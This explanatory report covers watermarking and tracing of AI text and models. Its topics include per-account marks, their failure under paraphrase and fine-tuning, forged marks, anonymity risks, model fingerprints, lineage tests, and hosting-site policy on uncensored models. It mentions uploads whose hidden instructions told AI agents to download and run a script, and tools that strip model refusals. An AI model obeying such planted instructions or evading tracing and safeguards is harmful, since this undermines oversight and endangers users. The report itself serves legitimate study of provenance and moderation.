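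That is still much too high for accusing anyone. Fu and Russell tuned their thresholds on sample texts and did not fix a very low error rate in advance, so a cautious provider could reduce false alarms but would miss more marked text. Splitting the words also leaves fewer to identify the user. In their main comparison, the share of texts that the system classified correctly, including identifying the right user where there was one, fell from 75% to 72%.

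*DERMARK* (2025) explains that how much information a watermark can carry about a user depends on the text's entropy, roughly how much freedom the model had when choosing its words. Picking out one account from 100,000 takes at least 17 bits, even if the watermark is never damaged, and a short factual reply may not have room for them.

Users might also combine text from several accounts to make it harder to trace. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) proves that a provider can still trace text to users who work together like this and adapt their requests to earlier answers. The method builds on an existing watermark that shows only whether text is marked, and it keeps that watermark's resistance to editing. The method doesn't help when users have the model's weights.

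### Edited text and forged marks

Even a correct match doesn't show that the model wrote the text, because many people write something themselves and then ask a chatbot to improve it.

Anthropic now watermarks Claude's output to comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that the mark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. A translation carries the mark throughout, even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word. Proofreading leaves much less of a mark, and Anthropic expects that a few corrected commas may not register at all. However, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that the company warned that human writing could trigger detection even if Claude had only proofread, formatted or translated it.

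This watermark could give a false impression of who wrote a text. A student who asked a chatbot to tidy up an essay might look the same as one who asked it to write the essay. Because the watermark doesn't identify users, such a mistake can't lead straight to an account, but it could if each account had its own mark.

A provider could leave edited text unmarked. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (Aremu, Poppi and Lukas, 2026) describes a system in which the provider writes rules for different kinds of request and a small language model decides which rule applies. In a test with 100 editing requests, the system correctly left the watermark off every response, while two standard configurations marked them all. When a weaker model chose the rules, the share of all requests handled correctly fell from 100% to 75%, mostly because the system marked editing requests.

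The same experiments show how much rewriting can weaken a word-level mark. The system detected 97.5% of marked texts in their original form. It used a stronger mark on requests that seemed prone to misuse, but still detected only 14% to 17% of those texts after an automatic paraphraser had rewritten them. Watermarks may therefore mainly catch people who didn't think to hide where their text came from.

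A watermark that is harder to lose may also survive changes that reverse the meaning of a text. Somebody could turn another user's harmless article into an abusive one that still carried the first user's mark.

Someone might also try to forge a mark. Most research on this concerns harmful text that seems to come from a particular company's model, whereas a forged account mark would point to a person. Zhang and colleagues suggest that word-level marks are easier to imitate than theirs, but they assume the attacker only wants to remove the mark, not to frame somebody.

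One defence against forgery, first published in 2025, uses several secret keys. The provider picks one at random for each text and later accepts a text as genuine only if it detects a mark with exactly one key. Under certain assumptions, a forger who can't tell which texts used which key succeeds in at most 50% of attempts with two keys, and this limit falls towards 37% as the number of keys grows. The guarantee is much less useful against a forger who needs only one success than against one who needs every forgery to work. Aremu, Poppi and Lukas describe how to add the defence to their system, but they didn't test it against forgeries.

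### Anonymity

People sometimes have good reasons to hide who wrote a text. For example, someone reporting misconduct at work might ask a chatbot to rephrase the complaint so that colleagues won't recognise their style. Fu and Russell point out that a user's invisible mark could let someone trace the rephrased text back to the whistleblower's account.

They also argue in favour of account marks. A provider that can trace spam after it appears has less need to monitor every customer's requests. If it tells its users about the mark, marking could be less intrusive than reading all their requests.

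Aremu, Zhang and Lukas (2026) argue in *Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* that watermarks add to the request logs providers often keep, because a watermark stays in the text wherever someone publishes it, while the logs stay with the provider. If the police get a detector and the list of users' keys for one investigation, and keep them, they can go on tracing everything those users publish with the model's help.

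To test how well watermarks can trace outputs to an account, researchers gave each of 16 simulated users a separate key. With nine text watermarks and three image watermarks, someone who held all the keys traced at least 96% of the outputs to the right user. The separate keys were enough to tell users apart, so none of the watermarks contained a name or number.

The test allowed a 1% false alarm rate for each key. That may be tolerable with 16 users, but with 100,000 it would falsely match about 1,000 of them, so the 96% figure is weak evidence of how well a search of a large service would work.

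An outsider without any keys could sometimes identify users too. Aremu, Zhang and Lukas trained a classifier on texts whose users they knew, all watermarked with the method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. With 4,000 training texts from each user, it picked the right user out of 16 for 73% of new texts, compared with about 6% for guessing. It did little better than guessing when the texts had no watermark or when everyone shared a key, so it must have been identifying users by their watermarks rather than by their choice of subject.

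Few people publish 4,000 texts under their own name with the help of one chatbot, and the classifier did little better than chance with only 100 texts from each user. A company account that publishes automated product descriptions might easily reach 4,000. The researchers tested only one text watermark, in a version that used just the previous word to make its lists. They expect watermarks designed to be undetectable without the key to reveal less, but they didn't test any.

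The same search can also go wrong when the target is one person. A classifier trained to recognise one user's texts found all 100 of them, but it also flagged 48 of the 1,500 texts by the other 15 users, so about a third of the texts it flagged were by somebody else. On the open internet, where the target's texts would be much rarer, nearly all the flagged texts could be by other people.

To reduce the threat to anonymity, the provider could have groups of users share a key, although it could then trace a text only to the group. It could also change keys regularly, which helps only if the observer can't link each new key to the one it replaced. A third option is to limit who has the detector. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, law enforcement, journalists, researchers and schools among those eligible for its detector, but a detector for a mark that carries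 no account information can't identify the user.

In *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models*, Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026) propose detection keys that work only on certain subjects. For example, a conference could give each senior reviewer a key for papers in their own field. Marked text in other fields would look unmarked to that reviewer. This would stop someone with one key from scanning a person's posts to learn when they use AI for medical or personal matters. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it wouldn't stop a reviewer from misusing the key within their field.

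Zhang and colleagues say that PersonaMark can use anonymous identifiers and needn't store personal data. This protects users if someone steals only the list of identifiers. But the company must still record somewhere which identifier belongs to whom, because it wants to hold particular users or employees responsible.

### From an account to an accusation

Someone could lose their account, their job or a place at university because of a false match. Fernandez et al. and Fu and Russell both treat a false accusation as a more serious error than a missed watermark. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) recommends encrypting or otherwise protecting the identifiers in a watermark, and not using a detected mark as the only evidence in a serious case.

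Even if the company has found the right account, it still has to find out who was using it. Several colleagues may share a login, and a criminal may use a stolen one.

Anyone judging a watermark match would need to know how many accounts the company searched, how long the text was and whether the company chose its threshold beforehand. A match with a z-score of 4.2 is much stronger evidence if the company tested one employee than if it tested 100,000 customers.

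The best check on a watermark match is probably the provider's log, which can show whether the account received the text and what its user asked for. The two main objections to account watermarks, loss of privacy and false accusation, therefore conflict, because a provider that deletes its logs to protect privacy also deletes the record that could clear an innocent user. A provider that keeps complete logs can often search them for the text directly, so the watermark adds much less.

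## Marks in the weights and tests of a model's origin

Account watermarks such as PersonaMark depend on software that the provider runs, so text from a copy of the model on someone's home computer carries no mark. To trace an open-weight model, a developer needs evidence contained in the weights themselves. It could train a watermark into them, give each downloader a slightly different copy, or test whether a suspicious model descends from its own. People who fear that somebody will train a model on their writing can also mark the writing before sharing it.

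### Watermarks in the weights

Developers have two main ways to make a model produce marked text without extra software. In distillation, they train a model to copy the skewed choices of another model whose software favours the green words of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. GaussMark, which takes less computation, adds a small pattern of random noise to some of the weights and uses that pattern as the key. To check a text, the tracer calculates which small changes to those weights would make the text more likely, and tests whether these changes line up with the noise.

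In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues tested whether such marks survive the changes people ordinarily make to open models. They marked Llama-2-7B, altered it in various ways and generated 100 passages of 200 tokens from each version. The table gives the share of passages the detector recognised as marked, at a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unmarked text.

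| Change to the model | Distilled mark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked model | 50% | 68% |
| Short adapter training on maths | 99% | 97% |
| Short adapter training on web text | 76% | 86% |
| Short full fine-tuning on maths | 75% | 69% |
| Short full fine-tuning on web text | 35% | 48% |

Both the distilled mark and GaussMark survived compression almost completely, which is useful because so many models are shared as compressed copies. Fine-tuning did much more damage. After longer full fine-tuning on web text, the detector recognised 22% of passages with the distilled mark and 29% with GaussMark. Each figure rests on only 100 passages and could be off by up to about 10 points, but the difference between compression and fine-tuning is clear. Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that no existing method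 was durable enough.

The maths results overstate how well the mark survives, because the test passages continued news articles. On maths text, the mark faded significantly. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, found the same pattern in a newer Llama model, using a stricter 1% false alarm rate. Detection fell from about 98% before fine-tuning to 15–25% on the fine-tuning subject and 28–40% on other subjects.

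If someone fine-tunes a marked model on a colleague's emails, the mark will probably fade fastest in emails that sound like the colleague, which are the ones anybody would want to trace. But Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned on tens of thousands of examples, and training on 75 emails might leave more of the mark intact.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, and people have shared over 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. Scharff and colleagues made a distilled mark more resistant to merging. At each step of training, they temporarily mixed the model with the unmarked original and adjusted the weights so that the mixture also produced marked text. This raised detection after merging by 25 percentage points on average. Merging two fine-tuned models also partly restored the mark that fine-tuning had weakened.

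*OpenStamp*, a newer method by Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), changes only the model's last layer, which scores every possible next word. The change favours different words in different contexts, but similar words in contexts with similar meanings, so the mark survives rephrasing better. To check a text, the tracer compares how likely it is under the marked model and under the unmarked original. The method recognised at least 99% of marked passages at a 1% false alarm rate.

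In *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) flag a text if it is at least 100 times as likely under the marked model as under the original. For texts that the original model wrote, the ratio of the two likelihoods averages 1, so it can reach 100 at most 1% of the time. In their tests, none of the 500 passages from either of two original models reached 100.

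The guarantee covers only text written by the original model. The typical ratio differs for human writing and for other models, and Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that no single calculation gives a valid error rate for every source. Someone who wants to rule out a human author would therefore need to test the detector on similar human writing first.

Shekhar and colleagues also found that compression hardly affected the OpenStamp mark, but short adapter training cut detection from 94.8% to 28.8% for a Llama model and from 85.4% to 11.6% for a Mistral model. The test passages were only 64 tokens long, so longer texts should be easier to recognise. Some of the signal also remained after training, since a random passage from the fine-tuned Llama model still scored higher than one from the unmarked original 97.5% of the time.

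OpenStamp works only if the developer keeps the original weights secret, so it can't help with models whose weights are already public. Other methods could mark a new version of such a model, but the old version would stay in circulation. None of these methods would help trace CopyCop's articles if CopyCop generates them with a version of Llama 3, as Recorded Future believes. Even a working mark shows only that the text came from a certain model or one of its derivatives, which thousands of people may be running.

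### When only a few texts come from the model

A watermark in every answer also marks the writing of people who use the model innocently. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to watermark only harmful text. At a 1% false alarm rate, the detector flagged 50% of 300 harmful passages, each 200 tokens long, and less than 1% of the model's ordinary answers.

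The paper doesn't test whether this mark survives fine-tuning. This is a serious omission because the people most likely to produce harmful text often use altered models. The mark would also miss a forged resignation letter or a request for a loan, since neither looks harmful out of context.

Even if the mark survived perfectly, most of the texts a detector flagged could be innocent. Suppose a social network scans 100,000 posts, of which 100 are harmful posts from the marked model. If the detector flags 50 of these and 1% of the other 99,900, it flags 1,049 posts in total, and only about 5% of them are harmful posts from the marked model.

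In general, if a share $s$ of all texts come from the model, and the detector flags a share $d$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, the share of flagged texts that really come from the model is

$$\frac{sd}{sd+(1-s)f}.$$

| Texts that come from the model | Flagged texts that really do |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 85% |
| 1 in 100 | 34% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |

The same test result can therefore be good evidence in one setting and nearly worthless in another. If investigators already know that a fake news site uses either this model or one other, a flagged article probably came from this model. But a post flagged in a scan of the whole internet probably came from another source. If 1 in 1,000 scanned posts come from the model, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 2,000, with no loss of detection, for half the flagged posts to be the model's.

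The real false alarm rate can also be higher than the advertised one. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, point out that many watermarks guarantee a rate only on average over all possible keys, while a developer chooses one key and keeps using it. By chance, a key may match features that many ordinary texts share, which raises its false alarm rate. Across the 1,000 GaussMark keys the researchers tested, the rate averaged 1%, as promised, but on the worst of 12 collections of text, 17% of the keys had a rate above 1.5%. At 1.5%, the share of genuine posts in the social network example falls from 5% to 3%.

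Dao and colleagues recommend a much stricter threshold. For a target false alarm rate of 1%, they would flag a text only if its calculated probability of arising by chance is below 1 in 40,000. No GaussMark key then had a false alarm rate above 1.5% on any collection, and detection fell from 99.4% to 89.4%. If the actual false alarm rate were 1 in 40,000, about 97% of flagged texts would be genuine even if only 1 in 1,000 texts came from the model. But those detection rates are for passages of about 1,000 tokens from an unaltered model. A strict threshold reduces detection more on short passages, and presumably after fine-tuning too.

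### Fingerprinting a service

Investigators can identify the model behind a chatbot service much more easily than the model that wrote a single post, because they can ask the service for as much text as they need. Model fingerprints use this access. In older versions, the developer trains the model to give an unusual answer to a few secret questions, then puts those questions to a suspected service.

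Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues train the model to watermark only its French answers, rather than training it to answer secret questions. To test whether a service uses the model, the developer sends the service 1,000 ordinary French prompts and checks the combined answers for the watermark.

Testing many answers together can reveal a mark that is too weak to detect in one. The z-score of a green-word test grows with the square root of the amount of text. If fine-tuning has weakened the mark until a single answer gives an average z of only 0.3, which is useless as evidence, 1,000 answers together give about 9.5, which is very strong evidence.

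The fingerprint survived every change the researchers made to three models with 1 to 8 billion weights, including compression, adapter training, full fine-tuning and even fine-tuning on French conversations. The test succeeded in all five runs under each condition and never identified an unmarked model as marked. Two older methods based on secret questions failed in most of the fine-tuning tests.

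French speakers get worse answers from the marked model. An AI judge's average score for the largest model's French answers fell from 6.9 to 4.8 out of 10, although accuracy on a French benchmark hardly changed. The developer could choose a weaker mark and ask the model more questions when testing for it.

A developer could use such a fingerprint to identify the model behind a service like Muah.AI, which had renamed two uncensored models, if the originals carried one. The service might have records of its customers. A model on a private computer can't be tested this way because only its user can send it questions.

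A fingerprint doesn't prove ownership by itself. Gloaguen and colleagues warn that someone could add one to another person's model and then claim to own the model. They expect a court to want other evidence, such as training records or electricity bills.

### A different mark in each copy

Film studios put a different invisible mark in each copy of a film so they can trace a leak to whoever received that copy. Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, adds that marks in films shown at cinemas can reveal where and when somebody made an illegal recording, even down to the seat. Iofinova and colleagues suggest it may be possible to do the same for language models by slightly changing the weights of each downloaded copy, but they didn't test this.

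Someone tracing a leaked model would need the leaked file and a list of who received which copy. This is in one respect easier than tracing a text to an account, because a file with billions of weights has room for a much longer identifier than a few paragraphs do. An identifier of 22 bits is enough to give each of the roughly 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b its own number. A developer could use many more bits to allow for damage.

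Suppose each copy carries a random 64-bit identifier, and somebody alters a leaked copy so that only 56 of the bits are still correct. The chance that an unrelated identifier would match at least 56 bits is about 3 in 10 billion. Across 3 million innocent downloads, the expected number of false matches is about 0.0008.

This calculation assumes that the mark mostly survives. Judging by results for other marks in weights, compression would probably do it little harm, but fine-tuning and merging might do a lot. Training a separate watermark into each of millions of copies would also be far too expensive. Fernandez's thesis includes a way to mark the weights of large models without training, which would suit this purpose better.

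Several downloaders could also combine their copies. The result may carry a mixture of their marks, or a mark close to that of someone who had no part in it. Codes designed for films and other media can still identify at least one member of such a group, but the necessary length grows roughly with the square of the group's size. A model has plenty of room for a long code, though it is less certain that the code would remain readable after merging and fine-tuning.

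Forgery would also matter more if every copy had its own mark, because a forger could then frame a particular person. Gloaguen and colleagues regard forged marks as a minor problem for open models because developers usually release one identical model to everyone, and a user can already make it write harmful text with a genuine mark.

When a model's licence lets anyone share it, the mark would often lead to the wrong person. Most people who run an uncensored model got it from somebody who had altered or compressed a copy, not from the original developer. The mark would identify whoever downloaded the original, who may have done nothing wrong. Marking each copy differently would also make it harder for users to check a file for tampering, since they normally compare its checksum with a published one that is the same for everyone.

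The method is much better suited to the drug company in the scenario by Zhang, Lv and colleagues. If 200 employees each received a marked copy and one copy appeared on a hosting site, the company would know whose copy it was. The company would still have to find out whether that employee leaked the copy or somebody stole it from their computer.

### Lineage tests

When nobody marked the original model, a lineage test can still compare two models' weights or answers to assess whether one was made from the other.

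Comparing the weights of two models can give very strong evidence of whether one was derived from the other. Developers normally set a model's weights to random numbers before training, so two models trained separately end up with unrelated weights even if they learned from similar text. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and usually stays close to them.

Adapters leave an especially clear trace. As explained earlier, merging an adapter into a model replaces a matrix $W$ with $W + BA$. Subtracting the parent's matrix from the derivative's leaves

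$$(W + BA) - W = BA,$$

which has a rank of at most 16 if the adapter has rank 16. The difference between two unrelated matrices of the same size, with 4,096 rows and columns, would almost certainly have a rank of 4,096. A comparison with the original can therefore reveal that someone merged an adapter into the model. Compression adds small rounding errors, which blur this pattern but leave the two models very similar.

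Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues report that fingerprints read directly from a model's weights or internal activity have so far been robust and hard to notice. However, a tracer needs access to the model's weights to check them. The tracer can download a model from a hosting site, but a company that offers a chatbot doesn't normally share its weights.

Comparing two models' answers requires only the ability to send them questions, but the evidence is weaker. Unrelated models may answer alike because they learned from the same public text, or because one learned from the other's answers. An investigator therefore has to measure how similar unrelated models' answers usually are and check whether the suspected pair's answers are more alike. Heavy fine-tuning makes a true derivative harder to recognise, and poorly chosen comparison models make false matches more likely.

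Iofinova and colleagues propose automated similarity checks so that download restrictions on a model also apply to its derivatives, but they don't name a test or give an error rate. Even a low error rate would produce many false matches on Hugging Face, where Longpre and colleagues counted 1.88 million models. A test that wrongly matched 1 in 1,000 unrelated models would produce about 1,900 false matches in one search for a single model's derivatives. If the model had 100 real derivatives and the test found all of them, only about 5% of the matches would be right, so a second, more careful test of the matches would be essential. The same arithmetic applies to rare texts.

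Similarity between models doesn't show who copied whom. Two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct resemble each other because they have the same parent model, even if their makers have never heard of each other. Upload dates and training records can help to establish which came first. Even when a test shows that an abusive chatbot descends from a Llama model, this narrows the search for its maker very little, because so many people have used those models.

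### Marks in the training text

Unlike a model's developer, people whose emails were stolen or companies whose reports were copied want to know whether a model learned from their text. A watermark in the text can help, because a model trained on watermarked writing becomes slightly more likely to make the same word choices.

Sander and colleagues called this effect "radioactivity". In their 2024 study, they detected it with a p-value below 0.00001 when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if, in this case, the model had never learned from watermarked text.

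In *Leave No Trace*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the effect to build TRACE, a tool for data owners. It works in two stages, which may be years apart.

1. Before releasing any text, the owner has a language model rewrite it. A secret key guides the choice among suitable words, and only the rewritten version goes out.
2. When a suspicious model appears, the owner sends it questions from the data and collects about 100,000 tokens of answers. A second model estimates how predictable each token was. The owner keeps the 40,000 least predictable ones, where a learned preference has most room to show, and scores them with the key.

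If the model never learned from the marked text, the scores should average 0.5. If each score were either 0 or 1, the average of 40,000 scores would have a standard error of 0.0025, so an average of 0.51 would be four standard errors above 0.5. TRACE combines several such scores for each token, which makes it more sensitive.

The researchers tested three models, each fine-tuned on marked versions of four datasets. The table gives the p-values.

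| Training data | Llama, 3 billion weights | Phi, 3.8 billion | Qwen, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | $2.0 \times 10^{-172}$ | 0.05 | $6.4 \times 10^{-83}$ |
| General instructions (Dolly) | $7.5 \times 10^{-32}$ | 0.03 | $8.8 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | $2.2 \times 10^{-94}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-11}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-49}$ |
| Maths problems | $1.5 \times 10^{-44}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{-40}$ | $7.0 \times 10^{-36}$ |

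Ten of the twelve results are extremely strong. The other two, both for Phi, would be weak grounds for an accusation. An owner who tested 1,000 models that weren't trained on the data, using a threshold of 0.05, would expect about 50 false matches. The tiny p-values also shouldn't be taken literally, because they depend on assumptions about the scores that repetitive text can break. A sensible owner would run the same test on several models that can't have been trained on the data.

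Older methods gave much less consistent results in the same experiments. Some need comparable text that the model has definitely not seen, as well as the probabilities the model assigns to words, which a chatbot service may not reveal. TRACE needs only the model's answers and the key. An owner can also give each dataset a different key to find out which dataset somebody used.

The mark seems to survive further training fairly well. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that they could still detect it with high significance after training the models further on large amounts of unmarked text. As with the French fingerprint, even a faint preference may be enough for detection, because the owner can collect a lot of text from the model.

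A company could use TRACE on manuals, reports or answers to customers. If it gave each partner a version with a different key, a positive result could also suggest whose copy leaked. The method is less useful for the drug company's most valuable data, because nobody can reword a molecule's structure or a measured dose.

The rewriting is a bigger problem for individuals. Somebody who wants to protect their personal style would have to send every email through a language model, and their friends would receive the model's wording instead of their own. A model that an impostor trained on those emails would learn the rewritten style. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested whole datasets, so it is unclear whether a few dozen emails would leave a detectable trace. TRACE also has to be applied before the text is shared, so it cannot help people whose letters and posts are already public.

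A positive result shows that a model learned from the marked text, directly or perhaps through another model's answers. It doesn't show who trained the model, or whether they stole the text or found it on a public site. If the model is on a hosting site, an investigation can start with the account that uploaded it. But if an impostor keeps the model private and sends only a few forged emails, the text's owner can't query the model and may have only a few hundred words to test, instead of 100,000 tokens.

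## Controls by hosting sites and the law

A site that hosts an uncensored model or a model of a real person can restrict who downloads it, take it down or look up the account that uploaded it. The developer of the original model can't do any of this alone. A few sites, above all Hugging Face, therefore have much of the practical power over altered models. Hugging Face has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026).

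### What a hosting site can do

On Hugging Face, people must request access to a "gated" model before they can download it. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, uploaders choose whether to gate a model, and the default setting then automatically approves anyone who shares their personal information. Uploaders can instead approve each person individually. For gated datasets, Hugging Face shares the applicant's username and email address with the uploader, who can ask for more information.

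An automatic gate keeps hardly anyone out. It mainly gives the uploader a list of who downloaded the files, and the names on it may be false because anyone can open an email account under a false name. Manual approval is stricter, but somebody has to read the requests.

A site can also label models and ask uploaders to record which model theirs is based on. Both measures depend on uploaders being honest, but volunteers have disguised models that Civitai deleted.

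Hosting sites can restrict a model without deleting it. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan, a text model fine-tuned on posts from 4chan's politics board. Hugging Face first switched off the page where visitors could try the model, and later blocked all access to the model itself.

Removal works best against exact copies. In November 2026 Malspark, which studies malicious software, reported five harmful uploads on Hugging Face, most of them advertised as uncensored models. Two contained a Windows trojan, and three carried hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five by November 29, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the files still available from Ollama, which also offers models for download. KIberblick recognised the file without downloading it by its checksum, a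 short code computed from a file's contents.

Sites could share lists of such checksums. But changing a single weight changes the checksum, so this method doesn't catch derivatives.

### Download conditions that follow the model

At present, people can sometimes avoid an uploader's conditions by downloading a copy of the model from another account. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user complains of a long wait for permission to download several of Meta's Llama models. Another user suggests looking for a copy hosted by a different account that doesn't require permission.

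Iofinova and colleagues propose similarity checks that would extend these conditions to derivatives. A site could compare each new upload with the models that have conditions, and apply the same conditions to any upload that matches. This should work well for a compressed copy or a model with a merged adapter, because most of the weights stay close to the original.

Comparing weights to identify a model's parent would work less well for an adapter uploaded on its own. The file contains only the small matrices $A$ and $B$ and none of the parent's weights, so the site would have to trust the uploader's description or try the adapter with likely parents. This matters less if the parent is gated everywhere, since nobody can use the adapter without the parent.

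A merged model may combine models that have different conditions. Applying all the conditions would be the cautious choice, but a user might then need permission from several developers. A model trained on another model's answers could escape the other model's conditions altogether, since their weights needn't be similar at all.

Such checks produce many false matches on a large site, so a person should review each match before the site restricts anything. Somebody would have to pay for those reviews, and an innocent maker's model might be unavailable in the meantime.

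Uploaders could avoid the system by using a site without checks. Models released without conditions would have none to pass on.

Even a perfect system would do little about the impostor who most worries Iofinova and colleagues, someone who trains a model on a neighbour's emails at home and has no reason to upload it. The police could ask for a list of everyone who downloaded the parent model, but for a popular model that could be millions of people. The proposal seems more useful against models that people publish, such as uncensored derivatives and imitations of celebrities.

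### Hugging Face's rules and how it applies them

Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) describes consent as a core value, including consent to how models represent "people's identities and expressions". That wording could cover imitations of a person's writing as well as their face.

Hugging Face's current content policy is dated April 10, 2025, and ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, from a service that archives companies' terms, found it still in place in October 2026. Before uploading anything, users must take steps to minimise the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend or close accounts. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* quotes bans on harassment, on sexual content made without explicit consent, and on publishing someone's address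 without permission. A chatbot that gave out a woman's home address, as James Florence's did, would break these rules.

Uncensored models are harder to classify. According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, the policy restricts content that is designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, or that attempts to generate malicious code. But Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that a model with its safeguards removed wasn't necessarily designed for those purposes.

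Stokel-Walker reports in the publication Transformer that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which indicate that someone had removed their safeguards. This count depends on makers tagging their own uploads, so it isn't directly comparable with the totals from Lin and colleagues or 10a Labs.

In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. Its maker, who uses the name Audnai, still had several other models on the site in November. One was another uncensored version of GLM-5.3, which according to Audnai refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it, so the presence of such conditions does not indicate that a model is safe.

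Other makers' models advertised for cyberattacks also stayed online. The makers of one, also based on GLM-5.3, said they had tested it generating working ransomware and keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and not the others.

One possible explanation is that the site acts on reports or on what a model's name and description advertise. GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools* lists how a project is configured and marketed among the factors GitHub examines when someone may be using AI tools for abuse. Marketing is useful evidence of intent, but a maker can re-upload the same weights under a more neutral name.

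Hugging Face has been inconsistent about imitations of people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company removed several models that imitated the Chinese president singing, while similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. A co-founder explained one removal partly by saying that impersonation without consent broke the company's terms, a reason that would apply equally to the Biden models.

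Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion. A woman who found a sexual chatbot of herself might not want to draw attention to it. She could instead email the company's safety address, which a spokesperson mentioned to Transformer in 2025.

Removing an upload doesn't remove the copies other people have already made. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), anyone who publishes a repository gives other users a permanent and irrevocable right to copy and adapt it through the site, although a licence attached to the files can set different terms. The company may delete a user's own repositories after an account closes, but not other users' copies. Someone who uploads a digital twin of themselves and later regrets it can't rely on closing the account to remove every copy.

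Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on December 4 that regulators had not yet cleared the purchase.

Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would remain open to models from every developer and wouldn't require Nvidia's hardware. The announcement mentions improving safety but includes no plans for moderation. Nvidia could afford more moderators, but it profits when more people run models.

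### The case for leaving uncensored models online

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, a popular tool for removing refusals, regards refusals as censorship. Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that removing them "turns a model into an answering machine". On this view, a model that answers every question is a general tool, and responsibility for a crime lies with the person who commits it.

Security staff and some researchers may need a model that doesn't refuse, for instance to explain malicious code. Tse and colleagues add that open weights let defenders adapt a model and run it on their own equipment, and let testers attack it with the same tools criminals could use.

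Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, agrees that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering ready-made models to everyone. Woodward calls the site "a natural magnet for the bad guys". I find this persuasive for people without much skill, who gain the most from a ready-made model, but less so for skilled attackers, because deleting the models would barely delay them.

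A complete ban would also be hard to write. A site that banned every model that answers harmful requests would have to remove ordinary base models that never had safety training. It could instead ban only models whose safeguards somebody had deliberately removed, but some equally permissive models would then stay up. A site could reasonably make that distinction, since people seldom choose an unaltered base model to get around refusals, but the rule would be based more on intent than on danger.

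Andrew Arditi, a researcher whose work in 2024 helped to explain how refusals can be removed, told Stokel-Walker: "I honestly feel a bit torn."

### Legal duties of hosting sites

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has set binding rules for what it calls model distribution platforms, which are services that offer machine-learning models and let users upload them. The rules, in its *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), also apply to foreign companies to the extent that Australians use their services.

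A platform's terms must require uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that a model will generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. If the platform learns of a breach, it must enforce those terms, and in court it must produce evidence of what it did. It must also give users a way to report problems and must respond to reports promptly, according to eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026).

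The Australian definitions include written descriptions, so they apply to text models. They don't treat what somebody generates at home as part of the platform, but the platform must reserve the right to remove a model that people use to make material the definitions cover. The special duty to minimise risk before uploading doesn't cover fraud or imitating an adult's writing.

These rules have had some effect. eSafety announced in 2025 that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns, and warned that penalties for breaking the standard could reach 49.5 million Australian dollars. The announcement includes no figures on removals, and a change in what people can download is harder to verify than a change of terms.

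The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting companies to provide a way to report illegal content. A company that knows about such content and doesn't act quickly can lose its protection from liability, but governments can't impose a general duty to monitor everything users upload. In July 2026 the European Commission said it was examining findings that Hugging Face gave access to tools for sexual abuse images, as Brandstätter (2026) reported in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*.

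### What licences forbid

Developers often attach their own rules to a model. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that in 2023 all ten leading developers examined published a list of restricted or forbidden uses. Only three disclosed how they enforced the list, and two gave users a reason when they enforced it.

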